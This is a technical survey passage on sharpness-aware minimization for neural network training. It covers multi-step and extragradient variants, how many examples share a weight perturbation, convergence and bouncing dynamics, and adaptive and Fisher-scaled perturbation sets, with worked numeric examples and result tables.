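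One step may also suffice for SAM because many examples share each weight perturbation. A network can bend the loss around one image without affecting another, but averaging over many examples may smooth out some of the irregularities that mislead a single step. This explanation is plausible but untested in these experiments. SAM became more accurate when fewer examples shared a perturbation, which is slight evidence against it, but on CIFAR 32 images still shared each processor's perturbation.

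Holding the perturbation fixed during differentiation cannot explain the difference, since it leaves the gradient in FGSM training unchanged and the training still collapses.

The evaluation method probably matters as much as the radius. An attacker at test time can run many steps of PGD, so poor inner maximization during training leads directly to low robust accuracy. Nobody normally attacks the weights of a network trained with SAM. If researchers had judged FGSM training by clean accuracy alone, they would have missed the collapse in Wong and colleagues' table, because the collapsed networks classified 85% to 86% of clean images correctly, more than the PGD-trained network did. One-step SAM does well on clean accuracy, but the sharpness column suggests that it would do worse on a test of robustness to weight changes.

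### Multi-step SAM

For inputs, when one step is inadequate, finding a better inner maximum gives a more robust network. At a radius of 16/255, FGSM with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy even with early stopping, while ten-step PGD reached 30.7%. For weights, better ascent has usually improved test accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Chen and Zhou reported a larger gain with XSAM, which searches for the direction of highest loss. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 62.8% with SAM to 63.8%. Taking more ascent steps can also lower accuracy.

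Chen and Zhou examined why in their 2026 paper on a more faithful implementation of SAM. Starting from $w_0=w$, multi-step SAM repeats the ascent

$$w_{i+1}=w_i+\rho_i\,\frac{\nabla L(w_i)}{\lVert\nabla L(w_i)\rVert_2}$$

Multi-step SAM takes an ascent step from $w$ $k$ times and then uses the gradient at $w_k$ to update $w$. Each gradient along the way gives a good direction towards higher loss from the point just before it, but the last one may give a poor direction from $w$, because the path can curve. On a two-dimensional test function, the gradient after two steps pointed towards a region of high loss from the point where Chen and Zhou computed it, but towards a flat region when they applied it at $w$.

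This does not happen on every surface. For the toy loss $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_2^2)$ at $(0.01,0.01)$ with $\rho=0.1$, one step reaches a loss of 0.0235, two half-steps reach 0.0238, and the true maximum is 0.0243. The gradient at the perturbed point is 4.6 degrees from the $w_2$ axis after one step and 3.5 degrees after two half-steps, compared with 1.7 degrees at the true worst point. Extra steps help here because the Hessian is constant, but they can hurt when the curvature changes along the path.

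Chen and Zhou compared several ways of using the extra steps for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, dividing the best one-step radius equally among the steps. The table gives test accuracies in percent:

| Gradient used for the update | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the last point only (SAM) | 80.9 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Sum over all points after $w$ | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Direction found by search (XSAM) | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

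Summing the gradients, as an earlier variant of SAM does, works better than using the last gradient alone, presumably because the earlier gradients have strayed less. XSAM's advantage over SAM grows from 0.3 points with one step to 0.7 with four, mostly because SAM gets worse, but SAM's four-step accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between runs.

Unlike Foret and colleagues, Chen and Zhou do not push the last point out to the edge of the ball, so a curved path of total length $\rho$ ends less than $\rho$ from $w$. More steps therefore need not bring the last point closer to the true maximum. The decline in SAM's accuracy is evidence against this way of using several steps, but not against better maximization in general.

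### Extragradient versions

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich developed for a class of problems that includes min-max problems, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to step from the original point. Using the gradient from the trial point can keep the two sides of a min-max problem from circling the solution. SAM has the same structure, except that its trial step goes uphill.

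The optimistic gradient method is a related method that takes less computation because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial step. Xie and colleagues combined it with SAMPa, their parallel version of SAM, by giving the SAM gradient a weight of 0.8 and the gradient at the next trial point a weight of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the average gain over SAM was 62% as large as SAM's gain over ordinary training, and on CIFAR-100 it was 33% as large. SAMPa takes its ascent direction from a nearby point instead of from $w$, so the improvement probably does not come from a more accurate inner maximum. It could come from mixing gradients, which also helped Zhao and colleagues, or from the radius, which was twice SAM's.

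Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, put a downhill trial step before SAM's uphill one. Their method, EISAM, moves from $w$ to $y=w-\beta g$, adds the usual perturbation $v=\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, and takes the real step from $y$ with the gradient at $y+v$. It reuses $g$ for the perturbation, so an update needs two gradients, as in SAM. Unlike the classical method, it does not return to $w$. Both moves are along $g$, so they partly cancel:

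$$y+v=w+\big(\rho-\beta\lVert g\rVert_2\big)\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

With plain gradient descent, EISAM is therefore an ordinary gradient step of size $\beta$ plus a SAM step with a smaller radius. If $\rho=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, a gradient norm of 3 reduces the radius to 0.02, and at norms above 5 the second gradient is computed at a point downhill of $w$.

Fu and colleagues report that their method has higher test accuracy than SAM on several benchmarks and is less sensitive to $\rho$. They also claim that the trial step tightens a bound on the generalization error for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction. But the bound's leading term has $(1-\beta\mu)^2$ in its denominator, so a small positive $\beta$ makes the bound looser than it is without the trial step.

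Their curvature measurements are not evidence that EISAM finds a better inner maximum either. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on the training images fell as low as 667 with ordinary training, 50 with SAM and 77 with EISAM. On the test images, the lowest values were 798, 979 and 315. EISAM had the lowest curvature on the test images, but SAM had the lowest on the training images, whose worst-case loss both methods are meant to reduce.

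## How many examples share a perturbation, and where training ends up

Adversarial training gives each input its own perturbation, whereas in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) a group of examples shares one perturbation of the weights. Smaller groups give better test accuracy, and group size also affects the kind of flat minimum that training approaches. Because the perturbation has a fixed length, the weights tend to bounce around that minimum instead of settling at it.

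### One perturbation for m examples

Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on example $i$, and divide the $n$ training examples into groups $S$ of size $m$. Foret and colleagues use the name m-sharpness for the average, over the groups, of the worst rise in each group's loss:

$$\frac mn\sum_S\ \max_{\lVert v_S\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \frac1m\sum_{i\in S}\big[\ell_i(w+v_S)-\ell_i(w)\big].$$

Setting $m=n$ gives the sharpness in the SAM objective, and setting $m=1$ gives every example its own perturbation, as in adversarial training. To first order, m-sharpness is $\rho$ times the average length of the groups' gradients. Opposing gradients cancel within a group, so a large group can have low sharpness even when the individual examples in it have high sharpness.

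Suppose there is one weight and two examples, with losses $\ell_1=\tfrac12(1+3w)^2$ and $\ell_2=\tfrac12(3-w)^2$. At $w=0$ their gradients cancel, and the average loss is at its minimum. With $\rho=0.05$:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $w=0$ | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Rise in loss, shared $v=0.05$ | 0.161 | −0.149 | 0.006 |
| Rise in loss, separate $v=\pm0.05$ | 0.161 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
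| Gradient at the separately perturbed weights | 3.45 | −3.05 | 0.20 |

The shared perturbation raises the loss on one example and lowers it on the other, so the average loss rises only a twenty-fifth as much as it does with separate perturbations. The updates also differ. Ordinary SAM has no ascent direction here because the average gradient is zero, while separate perturbations produce an average gradient of 0.20, so the update lowers $w$.

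### Why smaller groups work better

Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a range of group sizes, and smaller groups tended to give lower test error. They also tested how well $m$-sharpness predicts the gap between training and test performance, using two tasks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The prediction improved as $m$ decreased, and sharpness over the whole training set, the version in their theoretical bound, was a poorer predictor.

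Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a single ascent step is often more accurate when fewer examples share the perturbation. They compared the sharpness reached after 100 ascent steps with the sharpness reached after one, at a radius of 0.1. The ratio tended to grow with $m$ and was about 10 for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 at $m=1024$. This is evidence against the idea that sharing a perturbation among many examples makes one step enough. But the accuracy of the ascent does not explain why small groups help, because training with ten steps at $m=256$ gave no noticeable improvement over one step. On CIFAR-10, the extra steps only moved the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05.

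Batch normalization was another possible cause, because smaller groups make its statistics noisier, which can reduce overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced it with group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each example. Groups of 4 examples still gave clearly better accuracy than groups of 256 on both CIFAR datasets.

Low m-sharpness does not seem to be the cause either. They trained one network by SAM with large batches and another by SGD with small batches. The SAM network was less accurate but flatter, even when they measured sharpness with $m=128$. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where the flatter network had 28.3% error and the sharper one 25.1%.

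For a linear classifier, m-sharpness at $m=1$ does not distinguish between solutions that minimize the training loss. Perturbing the weights by a vector of length $\rho$ can lower the margin on example $x$ by $\rho\lVert x\rVert_2$, whatever the weights are, so all these solutions are equally sharp. Perturbing the input by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can instead lower the margin by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, which depends on the weights.

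Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that small groups change which of the many perfect fits training reaches. They prove this for a diagonal linear network, the model that Karakida and colleagues also analysed, on problems where only a few inputs matter. In this setting, SAM's solution generalizes better than gradient descent's, and the advantage is larger with $m=1$ than with $m=n$. They analyse SAM without rescaling the ascent gradient, so the weights stop moving at a perfect fit for any $m$, because every example's gradient is zero there. The choice of $m$ must therefore affect the solution before training reaches a perfect fit. Whether the same mechanism operates in deep networks is less certain.

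### Approximating separate perturbations

Zhou and colleagues developed $\delta$-SAM to get much of the effect of separate perturbations from a shared one. They assume that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient $g_i$, so that its Hessian is $H_i=a_i\,g_ig_i^\top$ with $a_i>0$. A separate perturbation $v_i$ of length $\rho$ then changes that example's gradient by

$$H_iv_i=\rho\,a_i\lVert g_i\rVert_2\,g_i .$$

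The average of these changes is proportional to the gradient of the batch loss with example $i$ weighted by $a_i\lVert g_i\rVert_2$, which takes one backward pass to compute. The method perturbs the model's weights along this gradient, then updates them using the gradient of the unweighted loss at the perturbed point.

In the two-example case, the weights are 3 and $\tfrac13$, so the gradients no longer cancel. The shared perturbation becomes $+0.05$, and the average gradient there is 0.25, close to the 0.20 from separate perturbations.

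To estimate the weights, $\delta$-SAM adds a small random vector $r$ to the network's weights, subtracts it, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{|\ell_i(w+r)+\ell_i(w-r)-2\ell_i(w)|}{|\ell_i(w+r)-\ell_i(w-r)|}.$$

A lower limit on the denominator prevents division by zero. The method needs three extra forward passes, and training takes 18% more computation than SAM on average. Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over SAM when fine-tuning language models. On one dataset, MRPC, their results are close to those with separate perturbations. The estimates are noisy, however. All the examples in a batch share one $r$, so each example's weight also depends on the angle between $r$ and that example's gradient.

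### Bouncing across a minimum

Group size also affects what SAM does after it has reached a low training loss. On a parabola, SAM's lasting pull keeps the weight jumping back and forth across the minimum, and the size of the jumps follows from the update rule. If $L=\tfrac12hw^2$ and $w>0$, the SAM gradient is $h(w+\rho)$, and with learning rate $\eta$ the next weight is

$$(1-\eta h)\,w-\eta h\rho .$$

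When $w$ is small, the second term is larger and the step overshoots the minimum. Setting the next weight equal to $-w$ gives the size of the cycle:

$$|w|=\frac{\eta h\rho}{2-\eta h}.$$

For $h=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the weight jumps between about $+0.0026$ and $-0.0026$ indefinitely, whereas ordinary gradient descent would shrink it by 10% per step. Because the radius is fixed, the gradient at the perturbed point is always at least $h\rho$, however close $w$ is to zero. A smaller learning rate shrinks the cycle, but only a learning rate that falls to zero removes it.

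With several weights, the bouncing happens along the direction of greatest curvature. On a quadratic loss, each update multiplies the component along a direction with curvature $h_i$ by

$$1-\eta h_i-\frac{\eta\rho h_i^2}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

On the toy loss $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_2^2)$ with the same settings, if the weights bounce along $w_2$, the cycle has size 0.0125 and every step multiplies $w_1$ by 0.8, so $w_1$ shrinks to zero. If they bounce along $w_1$ instead, every step multiplies any small $w_2$ component by about $-30$, and the bouncing soon switches to $w_2$, the steeper direction. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that the bouncing ends up along the steepest direction from almost every starting point on a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction, if the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is unique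 and $\eta\lambda_{\max}<1$.

### From bouncing to a smaller largest eigenvalue

A large network usually has whole surfaces of minima, along which the loss stays the same while its curvature changes. A simple example is a valley $L(u,y)=\tfrac12h(u)\,y^2$, whose floor is the line $y=0$. Ordinary gradient descent stops moving along the valley once it reaches the floor. SAM keeps bouncing across it and computes gradients at a distance $|y|+\rho$ from the floor, where the slope along the valley is

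$$\tfrac12h'(u)\,(|y|+\rho)^2 .$$

Near the floor, each update therefore moves $u$ by about $-\tfrac12\eta\rho^2h'(u)$, which is gradient descent on the curvature with a very small step. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet describe the same drift in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) and point out that it uses a third derivative of the loss (the derivative of the largest curvature), although each update computes only two gradients.

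Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with the full training set as one group behaves this way under the following conditions:

- The loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks, and its minima form a smooth surface with positive curvature in every direction off the surface.
- The largest Hessian eigenvalue on that surface is always strictly larger than the second largest.
- Training starts where gradient descent with tiny steps would reach the surface.
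- Both $\eta\ln(1/\rho)$ and $\rho/\eta$ are small enough.

SAM then approaches the surface in about $\ln(1/\rho)/\eta$ steps and drifts along it for about $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps, lowering the largest eigenvalue. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, these are about 30 and 4,000 steps, ignoring constants. The last condition is awkward in practice. Foret and colleagues' ImageNet runs began with a learning rate of 1.0, twenty times the radius. The learning rate fell towards zero during training, while the radius stayed at 0.05.

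The theorem also covers the case where SAM keeps the derivative of $v$, which it normally drops. SAM then minimizes the one-step loss exactly, which favours minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low, because the ascent step turns towards the direction of least curvature. The preference for a low largest eigenvalue comes from SAM's usual update rule, which treats $v$ as constant.

### One example at a time: the trace

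When each example gets its own perturbation, SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian instead of its largest eigenvalue. Wen and colleagues prove this for updates that each use one randomly chosen example. They assume that the model has a single output and can fit every example exactly, and that the gradients of its output on different examples are linearly independent. Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ must again be small, and the result holds with high probability.

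At an exact fit, each example's loss curves only along the gradient of the model's output on that example. Near the fit, the example's loss gradient points almost exactly along that direction, so a single ascent step finds the worst perturbation. The update then lowers the only non-zero eigenvalue of that example's Hessian, which is also its trace. Over many updates, this lowers the average of the examples' traces, which is the trace of the whole Hessian $H$.

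The toy loss is the average of $\ell_1=w_1^2$ and $\ell_2=4w_2^2$, whose largest eigenvalues are 2 and 8. Their average is 5, the trace of $H$, while the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is 4. The two preferences can lead to different minima:

| | Minimum A | Minimum B | Which rule prefers the lower value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero eigenvalues | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2.5 | | |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 3 | SAM with the full training set | B |
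| Trace | 5 | 5.5 | SAM with one example | A |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 1 | 2.5 | Exact descent on the one-step loss | A |

Real training falls between the cases in the theorems, with groups of perhaps 32 or 128 examples. Wen and colleagues show that their proof does not extend to such groups because the weights cannot line up with the sharpest directions of two groups at once if those directions differ. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels also fails to meet their assumptions for the single-example case, since it keeps falling as the correct class's probability approaches 1 and never reaches a minimum.

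*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) gives evidence that lowering the largest eigenvalue is not what improves accuracy. A larger $\rho$ lowered the eigenvalue with both small and large batches, but raised test accuracy only with small ones. In one large-batch setting, accuracy fell slightly. A low trace does not fully explain the improvement either, since Dauphin and colleagues found that penalizing the trace helped little on ImageNet.

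### What a fixed radius guarantees

On the quadratic losses above, the bouncing is harmless because lowering the learning rate can make it arbitrarily small. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) shows that lowering the learning rate can fail to fix the bouncing on other losses and with random batches. Si and Yun study SAM as people normally run it, with a constant radius and a rescaled gradient. They assume that the loss is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move.

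For random batches, they also assume that each batch's loss is $\beta$-smooth and that the variance of its gradient is bounded. The last entry in the table additionally requires a bounded gradient. For a strongly convex loss, $\mu$ is the lower limit on its curvature. The table gives their guarantees after a large number $T$ of steps, with learning rates chosen to suit $T$:

| Loss | All data in every step | Random batches |
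|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Best loss approaches the minimum about as fast as $1/T^2$ | Loss at most $2\beta^2\rho^2/\mu$ above the minimum |
| Convex | Average squared gradient norm goes to zero, at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ | Average squared gradient norm at most $4\beta^2\rho^2$ |
| Not convex | Average squared gradient norm at most $\beta^2\rho^2$ | Smallest expected gradient norm at most $(1+\sqrt5)\,\beta\rho$ |

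Examples show that a remainder of this kind is sometimes unavoidable. For the non-convex case with all the data, Si and Yun use a sine wave whose minima are $1.2\rho$ apart. If the weight is $0.2\rho$ to the right of a minimum, the ascent step of length $\rho$ crosses the next peak and lands exactly at the bottom of the next valley, where the gradient is zero. SAM updates the weight with this zero gradient, so the weight stops moving even though the gradient at its own position is not zero. Nearby weights move towards the same position, so a smaller learning rate does not help.

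With random batches, convergence can fail even when the average loss is a simple bowl. In another example, the loss on some batches has a peak within $\rho$ of the weight. The ascent step overshoots the peak, so the descent step uses the gradient from the far side and moves the weight up towards the peak. This happens often enough to keep the weight away from the minimum of the average loss. If the average loss is convex but not strongly convex, the weight can get stuck at an arbitrarily high loss, whatever the radius.

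These are worst cases built around a known radius, and a real network might not behave like them. But they show that a convergence proof for SAM with a shrinking radius may not apply to the version people use.

### Rescaling and shrinking the radius

Without rescaling, the perturbation is $v=\rho g$, and its length $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$ goes to zero as the gradient does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that this version converges to a point of zero gradient on smooth losses when every step uses all the data and $\rho$ is small enough. For random batches, they also assume that $\rho$ decreases during training.

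Once training converges, it also stops drifting towards flatter minima. Si and Yun illustrate this with the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. The version without rescaling stops near where it first reaches the curve, as gradient descent does, while the rescaled version continues along the curve towards $(1,1)$, where the curvature is lowest.

Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, study the versions in between:

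$$v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2^{\alpha}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Standard SAM has $\alpha=1$, and the version without rescaling has $\alpha=0$. For a $\beta$-smooth loss that is bounded below, with all the data in every step and $\eta\le1/\beta$, they prove that for $\alpha>0$ the gradient norm eventually gets below any level above

$$(\beta\rho)^{1/\alpha}.$$

They call this level the stationarity floor. It arises because the perturbation can change the gradient by up to $\beta\lVert v\rVert_2$. Once this change is as large as the gradient, a step is no longer guaranteed to lower the loss.

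On the quadratic $\tfrac12\beta w^2$ with $\eta=1/\beta$, the gradient norm converges exactly to the floor. With $\beta=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the floor is 0.1 for standard SAM and 0.01 for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Without rescaling, the gradient on the same quadratic goes to zero if $\beta\rho<1$ but grows without limit if $\beta\rho>1$, a divergence that rescaling prevents. Adly and Le cite work by Dai, Ahn and Sra in which rescaling stabilizes training and keeps the weights moving along a surface of minima.

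Adly and Le remove the floor by replacing $\rho$ with

$$\rho_k=\min\Big\{\rho,\ \frac{\theta}{\beta}\,\lVert g\rVert_2^{\alpha}\Big\},\qquad 0<\theta<1 .$$

The method is unchanged while the gradient is large. Near a point of zero gradient, the perturbation becomes $\theta g/\beta$, which changes the gradient by at most a fraction $\theta$ of its norm. Every step then lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac\eta2(1-\theta^2)\lVert g\rVert_2^2$, so the gradient goes to zero. The rule requires an upper bound on $\beta$, which is rarely available for a large network.

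They tested the rule on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimizer test with a curved valley in two dimensions. Standard SAM still had a gradient norm of 0.003 after 800,001 gradient computations. The clipped method with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ reached a norm of $10^{-8}$ after 174,433, and ordinary gradient descent did so after 87,228. Gradient descent is therefore the better choice here if the only goal is an exact minimum.

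It is unclear whether exact convergence would help or harm a neural network's accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM also improves generalization without rescaling, so the endless drift along the valley floor does not seem essential. LE-SAM, which enlarges the radius as the gradient shrinks, corresponds to $\alpha=2$ until the radius reaches its cap, and it was more accurate than standard SAM on most benchmarks. Adly and Le's experiments do not answer this question because they used functions of at most five variables and did not measure generalization.

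## The shape of the allowed weight perturbations

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) normally searches a Euclidean ball around the current weights, so a weight of 10 and a weight of 0.1 may move equally far. In a ReLU network, sharpness then depends on the relative scale of the layers, even though that scale does not affect what the network computes. Adaptive SAM therefore measures each weight's change relative to the weight's size, and Fisher SAM measures how much a perturbation changes the network's output. A version from 2026 treats each layer's weights as a matrix and limits how much the perturbation can change the layer's output for an input of a given size.

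### Rescaling two layers

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, so multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha > 0$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that this rescaling makes the loss gradient $\alpha$ times smaller along the first layer's weights and $\alpha$ times larger along the second layer's, and changes the curvatures by a factor of $\alpha^2$.

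The smallest example has one weight per layer, an output of $w_1w_2$ and a target of 2, so that $L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-2)^2$. The points $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same output. With $\rho=0.1$:

| | At $(1,\,1)$ | At $(10,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | $(-1,\,-1)$ | $(-0.1,\,-10)$ |
| Gradient norm | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| Hessian eigenvalues | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |
| Loss after SAM's ascent step | 0.65 | 2.00 |

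At $(10,0.1)$ the ascent step takes the second weight almost to zero, so the output nearly vanishes. The general argument also sets a layer to zero. If we rescale a layer until its norm equals the radius, the ball contains a network in which that layer is zero and the output is the same for every input. The worst loss in the ball is then at least as high as that of the best constant function. Every minimum therefore has an equivalent with high sharpness, and rescaling can also make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

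Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, the size of the region in which the loss stays roughly constant, has the opposite problem. The region extends without end along the rescaled networks, so its volume is infinite at every minimum and all minima count as equally flat.

This objection applies to comparisons between minima and does not show that training ever reaches a badly scaled network. But scale does affect SAM's path. In Si and Yun's example, if the product $w_1w_2$ is a network's output, SAM drifts along the curve $w_1w_2=1$ without changing the network's function.

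Input gradients also depend on units, since preprocessing the images changes them. Adversarial training can avoid this ambiguity by defining $\epsilon$ as a limit on changes to the original picture and rescaling it whenever the pixels are rescaled, but weights have no comparable natural unit for defining such a limit.

### Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, let each weight move in proportion to its size. Let $T$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $|w_i|$. The uncertainty set is

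$$\lVert T^{-1}v\rVert_2\le\rho ,$$

an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of large weights. To find the worst perturbation of the linearized loss, write $v=Tu$, so that $u$ lies in a round ball. The first-order rise is $g^\top Tu=(Tg)^\top u$, which is largest at $u=\rho\,Tg/\lVert Tg\rVert_2$. Therefore

$$v=\rho\,\frac{T^2g}{\lVert Tg\rVert_2},$$

and the first-order rise in loss is $\rho\lVert Tg\rVert_2$.

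In the example, $Tg=(-1,-1)$ at both points, with norm 1.41. For $\rho=0.1$, the perturbation is $(-0.071,-0.071)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-0.71,-0.0071)$ at $(10,0.1)$. At both points, each weight shrinks by 7.1% and the loss rises to 0.65. The cancellation works for any rescaling that multiplies each weight by a positive constant, because the weight's gradient is divided by the same constant.

Scaling the perturbation by a whole layer's norm, as adversarial weight perturbation does, would cancel the effect of rescaling the whole layer. But it would not cancel the effect of rescaling a single ReLU, which multiplies the unit's incoming weights by a factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. Kwon and colleagues exclude layer-wise scaling for this reason. They allow scaling the perturbation to each convolutional filter by that filter's norm, which performed about as well as scaling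 for each weight separately.

In practice they add 0.01 to each entry of $T$ for stability, which makes the invariance approximate. They also treat the box Keskar and colleagues used to measure sharpness as a special case of their definition, but it fits the definition only loosely because its sides are proportional to $|w_i|+1$. For weights much smaller than 1, the box hardly changes with the weights, so the rescaling objection still applies.

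In a toy problem from Kwon and colleagues, the round ball stops training altogether. The loss is $|w_1\operatorname{ReLU}(w_2)-0.04|$, and training starts at $(0.3,0.033)$ with $\rho=0.05$. SAM's ascent step takes $w_2$ to about $-0.017$, where the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero, so the weights never move. Adaptive SAM here changes each weight by a fraction $\rho/\sqrt2$ of its size, so it cannot turn the ReLU off while $\rho<\sqrt2$.

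### How much adaptive scaling helped

Kwon and colleagues compared the methods on image classification, giving ordinary training twice as many epochs. The table gives some of their test accuracies in percent:

| | Ordinary training | SAM | Adaptive SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
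| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Adaptive SAM had the highest average for all eight networks on both CIFAR datasets, but its advantage over SAM was usually well under one point. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because Kwon and colleagues searched for adaptive SAM's radius but took SAM's radius for the CIFAR tests from Foret and colleagues. On ImageNet, the two methods differed by 0.24 points, only slightly more than the spread of 0.18 between adaptive SAM's three runs.

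On a German-to-English translation task, adaptive SAM scored 35.02 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The Adam optimizer alone scored 34.86, and SAM scored 34.78. On this one small dataset, SAM did not help and adaptive SAM helped a little.

Results with wrong training labels were mixed. At 60% wrong labels, a ResNet-32 reached 82.5% with ordinary training, 86.6% with SAM and 87.4% with adaptive SAM. At 80%, adaptive SAM was the worst of the three, at 67.7%, though its runs varied by 1.3 points. At 40%, SAM gained only three points over ordinary training, compared with about 25 in the original experiments by Foret and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues report the maximum test accuracy. If that means the best value at any point in training, it would hide the accuracy that ordinary training later loses by memorizing wrong labels.

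Kwon and colleagues also tried the $L_\infty$ version of their set, which gave lower accuracy than the $L_2$ version. Across networks trained with different settings, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the gap between training and test performance, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness.

The theory supports the method less than the experiments do. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound like the one for SAM, but their proof uses noise that is equally large in every direction. This noise has to fit into the narrowest part of the ellipsoid, whose half-width is only $0.01\rho$ because of the constant added to $T$. At their CIFAR-100 radius of 1.0, the complexity term is therefore the same as for a ball of radius 0.01, so it is larger than SAM's at a radius of 0.1.

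Ueno and colleagues also derived an adaptive SAM version of their rule for enlarging the radius during pruning. The full formula includes a factor for how much larger the remaining weights are than the average weight, but they leave this factor out in practice. If pruning mostly removes small weights, the adaptive perturbation is already larger on the remaining weights, so the rule without the factor enlarges it too much.

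### Measuring the change in the output

Kim, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *Fisher SAM* that scaling by the size of the weights is ad hoc. A large weight may strongly influence the output, and then a proportionally large perturbation changes the model a great deal. They propose limiting the change in the network's class probabilities, averaged over inputs. They measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

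For small $v$ the KL divergence is proportional to $v^\top Fv$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim f_w(x)}\Big[\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\;\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)^\top\Big].$$

Here $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $y$, and the inner average is over classes drawn from the network's own output. The quantity $v^\top Fv$ is thus the average squared change in log-probability, to first order. With the constraint $v^\top Fv\le\rho^2$, the linearized loss is largest at

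$$v=\rho\,\frac{F^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}} .$$

In the two-weight example, treat the output as the mean of a bell curve with variance 1. The loss is then the negative log-probability of the target, up to a constant, and

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&w_1w_2\\w_1w_2&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse, because raising one weight and lowering the other can leave the output unchanged to first order. The set is unbounded along such directions. Damping fixes this by adding a small positive constant $\kappa$ to the diagonal. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the worst perturbation for $\rho=0.1$ approaches $(-0.05,-0.05)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-0.0001,-0.01)$ at $(10,0.1)$. Both lower the output by about 0.1, so this set also removes the effect of rescaling.

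For a network with a million weights, $F$ has a trillion entries. Kim and colleagues keep only the diagonal and estimate it by the square of the batch gradient, which SAM computes anyway. The perturbation becomes

$$v_i=\rho\;\frac{g_i/(g_i^2+\kappa)}{\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2/(g_j^2+\kappa)}} .$$

Where $g_i^2$ is much smaller than $\kappa$, the perturbation is proportional to $g_i$, as in SAM. Where $g_i^2$ is much larger, the perturbation is proportional to $1/g_i$, so weights with steeper slopes move less. With $\kappa=0.01$, a weight with gradient 0.1 moves about five times as far as one with gradient 1. The damping constant $\kappa$ therefore controls how much the method differs from SAM, as well as preventing division by zero.

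The estimate also loses information when gradients from different examples cancel. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 on some weight, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0, so the weight appears to have no influence on the output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that Adam and similar optimizers also use squared batch gradients.

They report improvements in image classification, fine-tuning, training with wrong labels, and robustness to weight changes after training. These experiments test the squared-gradient approximation, so they provide little evidence about the full Fisher ellipsoid. *Monge SAM* (2025) notes that the Fisher matrix exists only for models that output probabilities, which limits the method's scope.

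Adaptive SAM and Fisher SAM both replace the ball with an ellipsoid $v^\top M(w)\,v\le\rho^2$, whose worst point to first order is

$$v=\rho\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}} .$$

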